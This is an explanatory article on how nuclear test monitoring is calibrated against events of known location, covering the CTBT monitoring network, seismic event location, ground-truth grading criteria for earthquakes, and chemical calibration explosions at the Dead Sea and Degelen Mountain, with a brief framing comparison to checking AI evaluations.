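# Known explosions and earthquakes as calibration for nuclear test monitoring, and whether AI models of known capability could do the same for AI evaluation

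## How nuclear test monitoring locates an event, and why it needs events of known origin

Nuclear test monitoring means detecting, locating and identifying nuclear explosions from a distance, mainly by the waves they send through rock, water and air. Seismologists check the worldwide monitoring network against events whose place and time they know independently: past nuclear tests, mine blasts, earthquakes with many instruments close by, and chemical explosions set off for the purpose. Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) have a related problem, because they cannot tell from a model's score alone whether an automated test measures what it should. A model of known capability might help them check the test, much as a known explosion helps seismologists check their network.

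### The treaty and its network

The network serves the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in September 1996. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in every environment. It is not in force because all 44 States listed in its second annex must ratify it first, and nine have not done so, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026): the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty has 179 ratifications, according to the same article, and 188 signatures, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature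 and fewer than a dozen since.

Until the treaty enters into force, a Preparatory Commission in Vienna builds and runs the verification system. The commission already uses the name of the body it is to become, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). Its network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), will have 321 stations and 16 radionuclide laboratories in 89 countries. A station is certified once it meets the technical specifications. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the following numbers for the end of 2025.

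| Station type | What it records | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground motion, sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground motion, sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air below the range of hearing | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |
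| All | | 321 | 293 |

Another infrasound station, in Antarctica, received its certificate on 5 October 2026 (University of Alaska Fairbanks, *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*, 2026).

The stations send their data to the International Data Centre (IDC), also in Vienna. The treaty's protocol (CTBTO, 2023) requires the IDC to combine automatic processing with human analysis, and to screen out events that look natural or look like non-nuclear human activity. The IDC gives governments an event's place, time and size, with uncertainties, but the States make the final judgement on what the event was. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, three seismologists at the Norwegian monitoring institute NORSAR, contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, where member states rely on the secretariat for such assessments.

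### From ground motion to a listed event

A State that wanted to test in secret would most likely do so underground, since an explosion in the air or the sea gives off strong acoustic signals and a great deal of radioactivity. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012) make this point in *CTBTO*, a handbook chapter written mostly by the organization's staff, and then describe the processing of seismic data step by step, with the settings used in 2012. They also note that the treaty's negotiators compared network designs by imagining an explosion of one kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.

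An explosion of about that size in a tunnel squeezes the surrounding rock and sends out P waves, which move the ground back and forth along their direction of travel. Slower S waves follow, moving the ground from side to side. The P waves reach seismic stations hundreds or thousands of kilometres away within minutes, but by then they may be weaker than the background noise from wind, surf and traffic.

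Software at the IDC processes the data from each primary seismic station in ten-minute blocks. It removes spikes and dead channels and filters the record into several frequency bands. Thirty of the 50 primary stations are arrays, which are groups of seismometers spread over an area. For these, the software shifts the seismometers' traces in time and adds them, which strengthens waves from one direction and partly cancels the noise.

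The detector then keeps two running averages of the signal's strength, one over about a second and one over about a minute. Steady noise raises both, so their ratio stays near one, but a P wave raises the one-second average first, so the ratio rises. In the example settings for a single station with a three-component seismometer, the software declares a detection on the vertical channel when the ratio passes 3.5 in the lowest frequency bands, or 6 in the highest. Another routine then moves the estimated start of the signal by up to two seconds to find the true onset. The IDC assigns these automatic onset times an error of 0.7 to 1.7 seconds, compared with 0.12 to 1.07 seconds for times an analyst has picked by eye.

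An array also measures the direction a wave came from and its apparent speed across the ground. Waves from far away travel deep through the Earth and come up steeply, so they reach all of an array's sensors at almost the same time and their apparent speed is high. As a rule of thumb, the IDC classifies a wave with an apparent speed above 11 kilometres per second as a P wave from more than about 2,200 kilometres away, 5.7 to 11 as a P wave from nearer, 2.9 to 5.7 as an S wave, and anything slower as noise. The exact limits vary by station.

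The software first groups detections from the same station that agree in type, direction, strength and timing. A program called Global Association then searches across stations for sets of arrivals that a single source could have produced. An event in effect needs signals at two primary stations (seismic, hydroacoustic or infrasound) to enter the automatic lists, which appear one, three and six hours after the data. Analysts review the last list, correct its mistakes and add events the software missed. The result is the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which includes only events with signals at three or more primary stations. The target was to publish it within ten days, or within 48 hours once the treaty is in force.

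This chain has worked on real tests. Ringdal and colleagues recount that the IMS detected all six North Korean explosions between 2006 and 2017. Locating an explosion accurately is a separate task from detecting it, and depends on a model of the Earth.

### How the locator turns arrival times into a place

The locator solves for four unknowns: latitude, longitude, depth and origin time, the moment of the explosion. It starts with a guess, usually from a coarse grid search. For each station, it looks up how long a P wave should take to arrive from the guessed source. The IDC's travel-time tables come from a standard model, IASPEI-91, in which travel time depends only on distance and depth, so the tables don't account for differences in the Earth's structure between regions such as Norway and Nevada.

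Origin time plus travel time gives a predicted arrival. The observed arrival minus the predicted one is the travel-time residual. If the table puts a P wave at a station at 12:05:30.0 and it comes in at 12:05:31.2, the residual is +1.2 seconds. The locator shifts the source so as to make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)², where σᵢ² = σ²(model) + σ²(measurement)

Here rᵢ is the residual of observation i and σᵢ is its expected size, which combines the presumed error of the table with the error in reading the onset. A doubtful reading therefore has less influence than a good one. The locator repeats the adjustment at least four times and stops when the source moves by less than half a kilometre and the origin time by less than half a second. The sum can also include direction and apparent speed, which are essential for an event with few stations. Analysts leave them out once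 they have more than six usable arrival times from primary stations, because the times are much more precise.

The estimated location comes with an error ellipse, an area on the map that should contain the true epicentre (the point on the surface above the source) with a probability of 90%. Its size depends on the σ values used and the layout of the stations. Seismologists describe that layout partly by the azimuthal gap, the widest angle around the epicentre without a station. A large gap makes the location less certain because a shift in the event's position can be offset by a change in its time. Suppose that every station lies to the east and that P waves cross the region at 8 kilometres per second. An explosion 8 kilometres farther west and one second earlier would produce nearly the same arrival times. S waves help somewhat, since the delay between P and S grows with distance. A single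 good station to the west usually helps more, shrinking the ellipse in the east–west direction.

### Scatter and bias

The computed location still has two kinds of error. One is scatter in the measured arrival times. Analysts mark some onsets slightly early and others slightly late, and noise hides the first swing of a weak wave. These errors are independent from station to station, so they tend to cancel, and the error in the average of n similar readings falls as one over the square root of n. If 25 readings each have a typical error of one second, their average has a typical error of 0.2 seconds.

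The other kind of error is bias, which comes from differences between the Earth model and real rock. Seismic waves generally travel faster beneath old, cold continental interiors than beneath young mountain belts. If a path runs through fast rock, the wave arrives earlier than the model predicts every time. A second station beside the first receives waves through much the same rock, so its error is similar. Adding stations reduces the bias only if their paths differ enough to make their errors different, and a network of a few dozen primary stations does not guarantee this.

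A location can be biased without an analyst noticing, as an invented example with round numbers shows. Four stations surround an explosion, to the north, east, south and west, and P waves travel at 8 kilometres per second. The wave to the east passes through fast rock and arrives one second before the table predicts, while the other three arrive on time. The locator weights all readings equally and holds the depth fixed. Its best fit is 4 kilometres too far east, with an origin time a quarter of a second too early. The residuals are −0.25 seconds at the eastern and western stations and +0.25 seconds at the northern and southern ones. These are no bigger than ordinary reading errors, so an analyst would probably accept the solution.

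Even a thousand explosions at the same spot would not show which fault the table has. They would average out the scatter and determine those four residuals very precisely, but three different faults in the table produce the same four residuals.

| Fault in the travel-time table | Residuals, east and west | Residuals, north and south | Where the true epicentre lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern path 1 s faster than predicted | −0.25 s | +0.25 s | 4 km west of the computed one |
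| Western path 1 s faster than predicted | −0.25 s | +0.25 s | 4 km east of the computed one |
| Both paths 0.5 s faster than predicted | −0.25 s | +0.25 s | At the computed one |

This happens because the fit turns any model error that resembles a shift in place or time into a shift in the event's estimated place or time. Only the rest of the error remains in the residuals. Analysts who study the IDC's bulletin can therefore learn that the tables contain errors, and often roughly how large they are, but they cannot tell from the bulletin alone in which direction its locations are biased.

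The error ellipse does not show them this error either. The IDC's calculation allows for errors in the table through σ(model), but it treats the error on each path as independent. With four stations on each side instead of one, the ellipse in the example would be half as wide and half as long, but the computed epicentre would still be 4 kilometres off.

Now suppose someone surveyed the explosion's position and recorded its firing time. The observed travel time along each path is then the arrival time minus the firing time, and comparing it with the table gives an error of −1 second for the eastern path and zero for the others. Seismologists don't have to estimate the position or firing time from the arrivals, so those estimates can't absorb any of the error. Even without the firing time, seismologists can tell from the known position that the eastern wave came a second early relative to the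 rest, which is enough to correct later epicentres nearby. With many known events, they can also count how many of the 90% ellipses contain the true epicentre.

Such a check is only as good as the independent location it relies on. For waves travelling at 8 kilometres per second, a 5-kilometre error in the "known" location can look like, or hide, about 0.6 seconds of model error. Seismologists therefore grade these events by how accurately they know the location, and call the better ones ground truth. The IDC's software can store what they learn in tables of time corrections for a given station, which vary with the location of the source. It has similar corrections for direction and apparent speed. Coyne and colleagues warn that biases in these two measurements can cause large location errors.

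### What a few kilometres cost

Seismic waves can show that an explosion occurred, but proving that it was nuclear generally requires detecting radioactive material. If none drifts to a station, the treaty provides for an on-site inspection once it is in force. The location then has to be accurate enough for the search to fit within the inspection area allowed by Part II of the protocol, which is at most 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres across in any direction. A circle of that area has a radius of 17.8 kilometres. If the location is less certain in one direction, the area can instead be an ellipse up to about 50 kilometres long and 25 wide.

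In the four-station example, an error of 4.5 seconds on the eastern path would displace the epicentre by 18 kilometres. If inspectors centred their search circle on the computed point, the real site would lie just outside it, even without any scatter. They would have little time and few people to correct the mistake, because an inspection lasts 60 days, can be extended by at most 70, and is limited to 40 team members except during drilling. The organization has rehearsed such a search on a large scale only three times, in Kazakhstan in 2008, in Jordan in 2014, and in Namibia in November 2026, with 250 experts, according to Africanews.

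In 1999, two years after the Preparatory Commission's secretariat began work, the seismologist Frode Ringdal organized an international effort to calibrate how the network locates events. It involved specialists from about twenty countries and included a workshop in Oslo every year for five years.

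## How an event earns a ground-truth grade

The calibration effort that Ringdal organized from 1999 needed events whose locations were known independently of the network being calibrated. The accuracy of those locations varies widely, because engineers can survey a shot hole to within metres but cannot survey the point deep in the crust where an earthquake began.

An event's grade is the letters GT, for ground truth, followed by a number of kilometres. The true epicentre of a GT5 event should lie within 5 kilometres of the listed one, with 95% confidence. The International Seismological Centre (ISC), which gathers arrival times from seismic networks around the world, has a widely used public collection called the *IASPEI Ground Truth (GT) reference events*. The collection is named after the International Association of Seismology and Physics of the Earth's Interior and uses the grades GT0,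 GT1, GT2 and GT5.

### Where the knowledge comes from

The top grade, GT0, typically goes to an explosion whose position and firing time someone measured on site. Past nuclear explosions on the ISC's list range from GT0 to GT5.

GT1 and GT2 events are mostly explosions, mine blasts and rock bursts (sudden failures of rock in a mine). Some left marks visible on satellite or aerial images. The image gives the location, but the time comes from seismic records, and the analyst has to match the mark to the right seismic signal. Other events happened in mines with their own underground seismometers, which can locate a source precisely. The ISC assumes that GT1 and GT2 events are shallow but does not know their depth.

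GT5 events are typically earthquakes in the crust, located from seismic waves recorded at nearby stations. Short paths help because the error from a wrong Earth model grows with distance. If waves travel through the rock 2% faster than the travel-time table assumes, the source seems about 2 kilometres too close to a station 100 kilometres away, and about 20 kilometres too close to one 1,000 kilometres away. Having stations on all sides also helps, because equal errors on opposite sides cancel when the epicentre is calculated.

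### Rules for local stations

Seismologists still have to decide how many local stations are enough and how evenly they must surround the earthquake. In 2004, István Bondár and colleagues published the first widely accepted set of rules, which they derived from simulations with randomly chosen networks. *Reference Event List (GT) for monitoring purposes*, by Lentas, Bondár and colleagues, lists the thresholds. An earthquake counted as GT5 if at least ten stations within 250 kilometres had recorded it, one of them within 30 kilometres. The azimuthal gap, which is the largest angle around the earthquake with no station in it, also had to be under 110°, and the secondary azimuthal gap, which is the largest gap that losing any one station could leave, had to be under 160°. An event recorded only by stations 28° to 91° away (roughly 3,100 to 10,100 kilometres) could reach GT25 at best, and at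 90% confidence rather than 95%.

These rules did not deal with clusters of stations. Ten stations might satisfy both gap limits even if seven of them were in one valley and shared much the same error. In 2009, Bondár and Keith McLaughlin therefore added ΔU, a measure of how evenly the stations are spread, and counted only stations within 150 kilometres. In *Revising the Seismic Ground Truth Reference Event Identification Criteria* (2025), Gallacher, Garth and colleagues, including Bondár and McLaughlin, replaced ΔU with another measure, the Cyclic Polygon Quotient (CPQ), and relaxed other limits.

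| Condition for GT5 | 2004 | 2009 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local stations | At least 10 within 250 km | Those within 150 km | At least 5 within 150 km |
| Nearest station | Within 30 km | Within 10 km | Within 10 km, or at least 5 stations with both P and S |
| Azimuthal gap | Under 110° | – | – |
| Secondary azimuthal gap | Under 160° | Under 160° | At most 210° |
| Spread of stations | – | ΔU at most 0.35 | CPQ at least 0.4 |
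| Distant recording | – | At 2° (about 220 km) or more | Same |
| Magnitude | – | Under 6.1 | Under 6.1 |
| Semi-major axis of the error ellipse | – | At most 5 km | At most 5 km |
| Depth | – | Solved for, not fixed | Solved for, not fixed, and at most 35 km |

The semi-major axis is half the length of the error ellipse in its longest direction. The conditions on this axis and on depth apply only after the ISC has relocated the earthquake using the local stations alone. Requiring a distant recording excludes earthquakes too small to help calibrate longer paths, and the magnitude limit excludes those that break too long a stretch of fault to count as a point.

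### ΔU and the penalty for extra stations

To compute ΔU, a seismologist sorts the directions from the earthquake to its N local stations and compares them with N evenly spaced directions:

ΔU = 4 Σ |aᵢ − (uᵢ + b)| / (360 N), where uᵢ = 360 i / N for i = 0, 1, …, N − 1

Here aᵢ is the direction to station i in degrees, and b is the average of the actual directions minus the average of the evenly spaced ones. Adding b rotates the evenly spaced pattern so that the two averages match. ΔU is zero if the stations are evenly spaced around the event and close to one if there are many stations and they all lie in the same direction.

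The even pattern has as many points as there are stations, so adding stations can raise ΔU. Four stations to the north, east, south and west give a ΔU of zero. With four more at 10°, 20°, 30° and 40°, the formula compares all eight with directions 45° apart, and ΔU rises to 0.44. The original stations are still there, so the earthquake is recorded no worse than before, but it would now fail the limit of 0.35.

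Gallacher and colleagues found the same effect in a real earthquake on the list, a magnitude 3.4 in New Zealand on 2 May 2018. The ISC had arrival times from 32 stations within 150 kilometres. ΔU was 0.293, the secondary gap was 127.7° and the semi-major axis was 4.58 kilometres, so the earthquake passed. Another 114 stations within that distance had not reported arrival times. If analysts had picked arrivals at all of them, the secondary gap would have shrunk to 120.9°, but ΔU would have risen to 0.465 and disqualified the earthquake.

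A seismologist could also turn a rejected earthquake into a GT5 event by deleting stations from a crowded direction, whether or not their readings were accurate. A magnitude 3.3 earthquake in Nevada in May 2020 had good stations all around it, but its ΔU was 0.859 because many of them were in a cluster. Countries with very dense networks, such as Japan, stood to lose entries because they had installed more instruments.

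### The Cyclic Polygon Quotient

CPQ measures how much of the circle around the earthquake the stations span. One draws a circle of radius 1, marks the direction to each station on it and joins neighbouring marks with straight lines. CPQ is the area of the resulting polygon divided by the area of the circle. Gallacher and colleagues compute it from the coordinates of the corners, but for points on a circle their formula reduces to a sum over the gaps gᵢ between neighbouring stations:

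CPQ = (sin g₁ + sin g₂ + … + sin gₙ) / 2π

Five evenly spaced stations have five gaps of 72°. Each gap has a sine of 0.951, so the sines sum to 4.755 and CPQ is 0.757, the highest possible for five stations. Stations at 0°, 30°, 60°, 90° and 180° have gaps of 30°, 30°, 30°, 90° and 180°. The sines of these gaps are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0, which sum to 2.5 and give a CPQ of 0.398, just under the minimum of 0.4. This layout also fails on the secondary gap, because losing the station at 180° would leave a gap of 270°.

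| Directions to the stations | ΔU | CPQ | Secondary gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 72°, 144°, 216°, 288° | 0 | 0.757 | 144° |
| 0°, 30°, 60°, 90°, 180° | 0.453 | 0.398 | 270° |
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 0 | 0.637 | 180° |
| The same four plus 10°, 20°, 30°, 40° | 0.444 | 0.710 | 180° |

An extra station adds a corner to the polygon, which can only enlarge it, so CPQ never falls when the network grows. In New Zealand, the 114 extra stations would have raised CPQ from 0.781 to 0.800. The Nevada earthquake has a CPQ of 0.784 despite its very poor ΔU.

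CPQ gives no protection against clusters, however. Seven stations in one valley hardly change the polygon, so the measure can't tell whether they dominate the solution. Gallacher and colleagues leave that problem to the ISC's location program, ISCloc, which has allowed for shared errors since 2011. If n readings each have a typical error σ, and any two of the errors have correlation ρ, the average of the readings has a typical error of

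σ √[(1 + (n − 1) ρ) / n]

If each station's error is one second and the errors are independent, averaging four stations reduces the error to 0.5 seconds. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, an invented value, four stations reduce it only to 0.92 seconds and a hundred stations to 0.90. ISCloc estimates the correlation for each pair of stations from the distance between them. Many stations crowded into one valley therefore count for little more than a single station, and ISCloc's error ellipse, unlike the IDC's, stays about as large as it should be.

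In 2009, the layout of the stations largely determined whether an earthquake was good enough. Under the 2025 rules, the layout mainly excludes hopeless cases, and the decision depends on the size of the ellipse that ISCloc computes. The new rules are therefore sound only if that ellipse accurately reflects the uncertainty in the earthquake's location.

### Testing the ellipse on 133 explosions

Gallacher and colleagues checked it with 133 explosions whose locations were known without seismology. For each explosion, they drew random subsets of the stations that had recorded it, ran ISCloc on each subset and measured the mislocation, the distance between the computed and known locations. This gave 124,811 usable runs with at least five stations each. Around 50,000 other runs produced no stable location. Bondár and McLaughlin ran a similar test in 2009 with 47 explosions and 15,000 station subsets.

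The semi-major axis was under 5 kilometres, as the criteria require, in 5,393 of the runs. The mislocation exceeded 5 kilometres in 151 of these, or 2.8%, which is below the 5% that a GT5 grade allows.

Across all the runs, the mislocation exceeded the semi-major axis in 11,923 cases. Gallacher and colleagues give this as 8.8%, which matches the total of 136,011 runs in their conclusion, but it is 9.6% of the 124,811 runs they use elsewhere. They also report that about 87% of the ellipses contained the true epicentre. The expected figure was 90%, so the ellipses were slightly too small.

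The runs gave weaker support for ΔU. As ΔU rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the 95th-percentile location error rose from about 4 to 9 kilometres, but many runs with ΔU well above the old limit of 0.35 were still within 5 kilometres of the truth. For most explosions the error fell as CPQ rose, but for a minority it grew, which Gallacher and colleagues attribute to stations with poor readings or to local rock that the Earth model leaves out.

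The 2.8% result covers a narrower range of networks than the new rules accept. CPQ was above 0.9 in all those runs, which requires at least eight stations even if they are spaced at equal angles. The rules accept five stations, for which CPQ can't exceed 0.757. Gallacher and colleagues acknowledge that this left uneven networks untested, so they also examined runs with a semi-major axis of up to 10 kilometres, which include CPQ values down to about 0.5. The mislocation exceeded the semi-major axis in about 7% of these runs. If the same share held for an uneven network with a semi-major axis just under 5 kilometres, about 93% of its locations would be within 5 kilometres, slightly below the 95% in the grade's definition.

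The number of runs also makes the test look bigger than it is. Each explosion had over 900 runs on average, all sharing the same ground and many of the same stations. An error in the Earth model at one site therefore affects hundreds of runs. For judging how well ISCloc does at a new site, the sample is at most 133 explosions, and fewer if several were at the same place.

### The list grows

Gallacher and colleagues then examined 47,161 earthquakes from 2018 to 2020 with at least five stations within 150 kilometres. The true locations of these earthquakes are unknown, so they used the semi-major axis of the ellipse as a proxy for accuracy. Only 0.02% of the earthquakes with a CPQ below 0.4 had a semi-major axis under 5 kilometres, which made 0.4 a convenient cutoff. Of the full set, 20,921 earthquakes met the rules for candidates, and 8,742 of those passed the final check after relocation,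 compared with 1,799 under the 2009 rules.

The list therefore grew. The old version has 12,278 events from 1959 to 2020, and the current one has 80,019 from 1959 to 2022. The two extra years explain little of the increase, since the old rules had been adding only a few hundred events for each year of data. The International Seismological Centre (ISC) keeps the old version as its *Legacy Ground Truth (GT) reference events*.

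Another method, which locates clusters of events together, produced 2,275 of the old entries. Bondár, Kohl and colleagues developed it in *Global Ground Truth Data Set with Waveform and Improved Arrival Data* to obtain GT5 locations or better. Waves from neighbouring events travel to a distant station through nearly the same rock, so differences in their arrival times give accurate relative positions. The ISC does not name this method among the sources of the current list.

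Events can later be removed from the list. The International Seismological Centre's *IASPEI GT update log* records the removal of three Egyptian earthquakes in May 2015, after the seismologists who had contributed them did a fuller revision and found that they failed the criteria. Even when a grade works as defined, one event in twenty lies outside its stated radius. In a list of 80,000, that could mean around 4,000 events, and the list doesn't show which ones they are. A single GT5 earthquake is weak evidence about one station's travel times, but a few dozen in the same region are much better, provided their errors are not all in the same direction.

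The extra events are also unevenly spread. When the list held 8,969 events, Lentas and colleagues found that few of the wave paths crossed the southern hemisphere, and they suggested collecting arrival times from temporary stations there. The 2025 rules add regions that had no entries before, but they still require five stations within 150 kilometres, which excludes most of the open ocean and any land without a local network. They also exclude earthquakes deeper than 35 kilometres, because seismologists know too little about how fast waves travel in the regions where those earthquakes occur.

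### Is seismic ground truth circular?

Even if every event on the old list was an explosion, at least 67,000 of the 80,019 events are earthquakes that the ISC graded under the new rules. It graded them using the error ellipse from the same seismic locator that estimated their positions. Checking a locator against these earthquakes may therefore amount to comparing one estimate with another.

The history of the list gives this worry some substance. *The IASPEI Reference Event (GT) List (1959-2017) Maintained by the ISC* reports that the ISC tested its present location method extensively on ground-truth events before adopting it. Gallacher and colleagues add that the method's developers, Bondár and Dmitry Storchak, used the original list, which contained earthquakes as well as explosions, to help scale the method's ellipse to 90% confidence. That ellipse now determines which earthquakes join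 the new list. Bondár also contributed to every stage, from the 2004 rules to the 2025 ones. In the review reports the journal Seismica published with the paper, the seismologist Anthony Lomax asked why its history of the criteria cited only the authors' own work. They agreed that this was an oversight and added other methods.

A graded earthquake can be used to check long-distance travel times partly because its grade depends on waves that travelled less than 150 kilometres through the crust. Seismologists who calibrate a monitoring network mostly want to know how long waves take to travel hundreds or thousands of kilometres through the mantle. An error in the long-distance travel-time table does not affect the local location, so comparing the table with observed arrival times can reveal it. An error in the local model can go undetected. ISCloc uses one standard model, ak135, for the whole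 Earth, so if the crust on one side of an earthquake carries waves unusually slowly, the listed epicentre shifts, and so does every long-distance residual computed from it.

The explosions are the other part, because their positions don't depend on a locator. They show that ISCloc's ellipse is about right where a good test was possible. But Gallacher and colleagues acknowledge that suitable explosions are few, come from a small number of sites, and were mostly at the surface in remote areas. Earthquakes begin kilometres underground, often in mountain belts with complicated rock, so applying the ellipse to them is an extrapolation. It is probably a fair one where stations surround the earthquake, and less certain elsewhere.

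Depth is the least certain part of an earthquake's location. At a station some distance away, waves from a deeper, earlier source arrive at nearly the same time as waves from a shallower, later one. A station almost directly above the earthquake helps to tell them apart, and so does the delay between P and S waves, which does not depend on the origin time. If P waves travel at 6 kilometres per second and S waves at 3.5, each second of delay corresponds to about 8.4 kilometres of distance. This is why the alternative condition requires five stations with both P and S.

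Gallacher and colleagues supported that condition by counting how often ISCloc could solve for depth instead of fixing it at a preset value. Among earthquakes without a station within 10 kilometres, it succeeded for 34.4% of those with no station reporting both P and S waves, and for 86.6% of those with five or more. Lomax warned in his review that such figures would mean little if the program used the number of nearby stations or of P and S readings to decide when to fix the depth. Gallacher and colleagues confirmed in their reply, now in the paper, that it does. ISCloc attempts a depth if, for example, there is a station within 0.2° (about 22 kilometres) or five stations within 3° with both P and S readings. An earthquake that meets the new condition thus meets the program's own condition almost automatically, and the percentages show only how often the calculation then settled on a depth,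 not whether that depth was right.

Lomax also asked why the rules put no limit on the depth error. The authors replied that ISCloc computes one, but that they believe ak135 biases it strongly and they cannot check it because their explosions were all shallow. Any depth rule on the list therefore lacks the kind of support that the 133 explosions give to the epicentres. This does limited harm to calibration, because a wrong depth mostly produces a wrong origin time, which shifts the residuals at all distant stations by a similar amount and leaves the differences between them nearly unchanged.

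The paper's second reviewer objected to reading too much into the explosion test. The reviewer argued that a correct 90% ellipse should contain about nine in ten explosions, so if it does, the result supports the program's error estimate and is not a new discovery about locations. The authors accepted this. It also means that the result depends on the program as well as the rules.

Thresholds that work in one region do not always work in another, either. In *Empirical criteria for the accuracy of earthquake locations on the Croatian territory* (2017), Belinić and Markušić relocated 330 events from the ISC's reference bulletin using random subsets of stations. They found that accuracy depended most on the distance to the farthest station and not at all on the distance to the nearest. For GT5, they required at least ten stations, all within 125 kilometres, and either a secondary gap under 200°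 or a limit on ΔU. But they treated the bulletin's locations as true, so any errors in them carried over into the Croatian criteria.

The ISC warns against using the 2025 criteria with locators they haven't been tested on. So far they have been tested only on ISCloc and a related program, iLoc, both of which allow for shared errors. A program that treats every reading as independent could calculate too small an ellipse for an earthquake with clustered stations, and CPQ would not detect the mistake. Gallacher and colleagues still recommend considering ΔU for such programs.

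## Underground and underwater explosions fired to calibrate seismic stations

Organisers survey the position of a calibration explosion and record its firing time themselves, so its known location does not depend on a seismic locator. This avoids the main doubt about graded earthquakes. The organisers use chemical explosives because the treaty bans nuclear explosions.

### The treaty's rules on chemical explosions

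Article IV of the treaty, as published by CTBTO, commits States to cooperate on confidence-building measures meant to help calibrate the stations and to clear up cases in which monitoring data might lead someone to mistake a chemical explosion for a nuclear test.

The measures in Part III of the protocol are all voluntary. A State that sets off a single blast equivalent to 300 tonnes or more of TNT is to notify the secretariat, in advance if possible. The notice gives the place, the time, the amount and type of explosive, the layout of the charge and its purpose. States are also to report once a year on their other blasts above 300 tonnes, and they may invite secretariat staff or other States to visit the sites. To help with calibration, States "may liaise with the Technical Secretariat" to carry out chemical explosions, or pass on details of explosions planned for other purposes. A Canadian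 statute would make notice compulsory for anyone who sets off a blast of that size, but Justice Canada marks the provision as not in force.

Few calibration shots reach 300 tonnes. Ringdal (1998) mentions one of 350 tons, fired underground in the Khibiny Massif in north-western Russia on 29 September 1996. He used it, with other explosions at known locations, to study travel times in the Barents region, where the standard IASPEI-91 table fits poorly. According to Ringdal (1999), experts advising the Preparatory Commission met in May and August 1998 and identified a need for travel times specific to each region, so that the IDC could locate events better.

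### Preparing and measuring a shot

Two series from those years are well documented. The Geophysical Institute of Israel fired three charges in the Dead Sea in November 1999, which Gitterman and Shapira, of the same institute, describe in *Audio-Visual and Hydroacoustic Observations of the Dead Sea Calibration Experiment*. Between 1998 and 2000, Kazakhstan and the United States set off three much larger charges, called the Omega series, in tunnels at Degelen Mountain, part of the former Soviet nuclear test site near Semipalatinsk. Михайлова, Аристова and Германова (2002) give the times and positions of the Omega explosions in *Годограф сейсмических волн по результатам регистрации сигналов от химических взрывов*, a Russian-language paper from Kazakhstan's Institute of Geophysical Research.

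| Shot | Date | Charge | Firing time (GMT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead Sea, first | 8 November 1999 | 500 kg | 13:00:00.33 |
| Dead Sea, second | 10 November 1999 | 2,060 kg | 13:59:58.21 |
| Dead Sea, third | 11 November 1999 | 5,000 kg | 15:00:00.80 |
| Omega-1 | 22 August 1998 | 100 tonnes | 05:00:18.90 |
| Omega-2 | 25 September 1999 | 100 tonnes | 05:00:05.85 |
| Omega-3 | 29 July 2000 | 100 tonnes | 06:10:04.03 |

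A shot calibrates only the seismic paths that start where it goes off, so the first decision is where to fire it. The Middle East needed known events because it had few international stations, complicated geology and thousands of earthquakes and mine blasts a year, some of which look much like a small nuclear test on a seismogram, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Dead Sea Explosions Trigger International Cooperation*.

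The choice of Degelen was largely practical. The United States was already paying to close the old test tunnels there through its Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, and an explosion in a tunnel could both close it and calibrate seismic stations. Ellefsen and Leith (1999) explain in *Processing of Seismic Tomography Data Collected at Tunnel 160, Degelen Mountain, Kazakhstan* that the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency picked tunnel 160 for the second shot because it was conveniently located and free of radioactive contamination. Soviet engineers had dug it in the mid-1980s to study the effects of two 500-ton chemical explosions.

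The organisers then have to choose a charge large enough for distant stations to record. The size needed depends heavily on coupling, the share of the explosion's energy that becomes seismic waves. Water couples very well, so a shot in a lake needs far less explosive than one in rock. The largest Dead Sea explosion had a magnitude of about 4.0. Lawrence Livermore puts a one-kiloton nuclear explosion, which has some 200 times the energy, at about 4.0 to 4.5.

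Gitterman and Shapira's team tested 25-kilogram charges at depths of 70 to 100 metres before choosing 70 metres for the calibration explosions. Most of the explosive was an ammonium nitrate mixture denser than the lake's very salty water. A steel buoy held the charge at the right depth, and a detonating cord ran from the surface to the charge. The second charge failed to go off on 9 November, so the team lowered two more units of TNT beside it and fired it the next day.

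Even the size of a charge needs checking, because other explosives do not release the same energy per tonne as TNT. For the third shot, sensors about 600 metres away measured a peak pressure one third higher than the standard formula gives for the same weight of TNT in the ocean. Gitterman and Shapira attribute the excess to the dense, salty water. After correcting for the water's effect, they calculated that the 5,000 kilograms of explosive were equivalent to 4,010 kilograms of TNT, which agrees with the manufacturer's figure of about 80%.

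To time the first shot, the team attached a small seismic sensor to the charge. On the second, the sensor came loose from its recorder, so they calculated the firing time from when the shock wave reached instruments in the water. For the third, they recorded when the electric fuses fired at the surface and added 10 milliseconds, the time the detonation takes to travel down 70 metres of cord at 7 kilometres per second. They estimated that the timing was accurate to 5 milliseconds. Satellite positioning fixed the firing point to within a few metres, but strong currents could swing the charge around its anchor, so they estimated that the location was accurate to 50 metres.

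Lawrence Livermore gives 20 metres and 20 milliseconds instead. Its seismologist Keith Nakanishi attended the planning meetings, so these may be the accuracies the planners were aiming for. The organisers' 50 metres is the safer figure because it allows for the drift they saw. Seismologists who use the shots can ignore the difference, because a wave travelling at 8 kilometres per second covers 50 metres in about 6 milliseconds, and an analyst's reading of its arrival is uncertain by at least 120 milliseconds.

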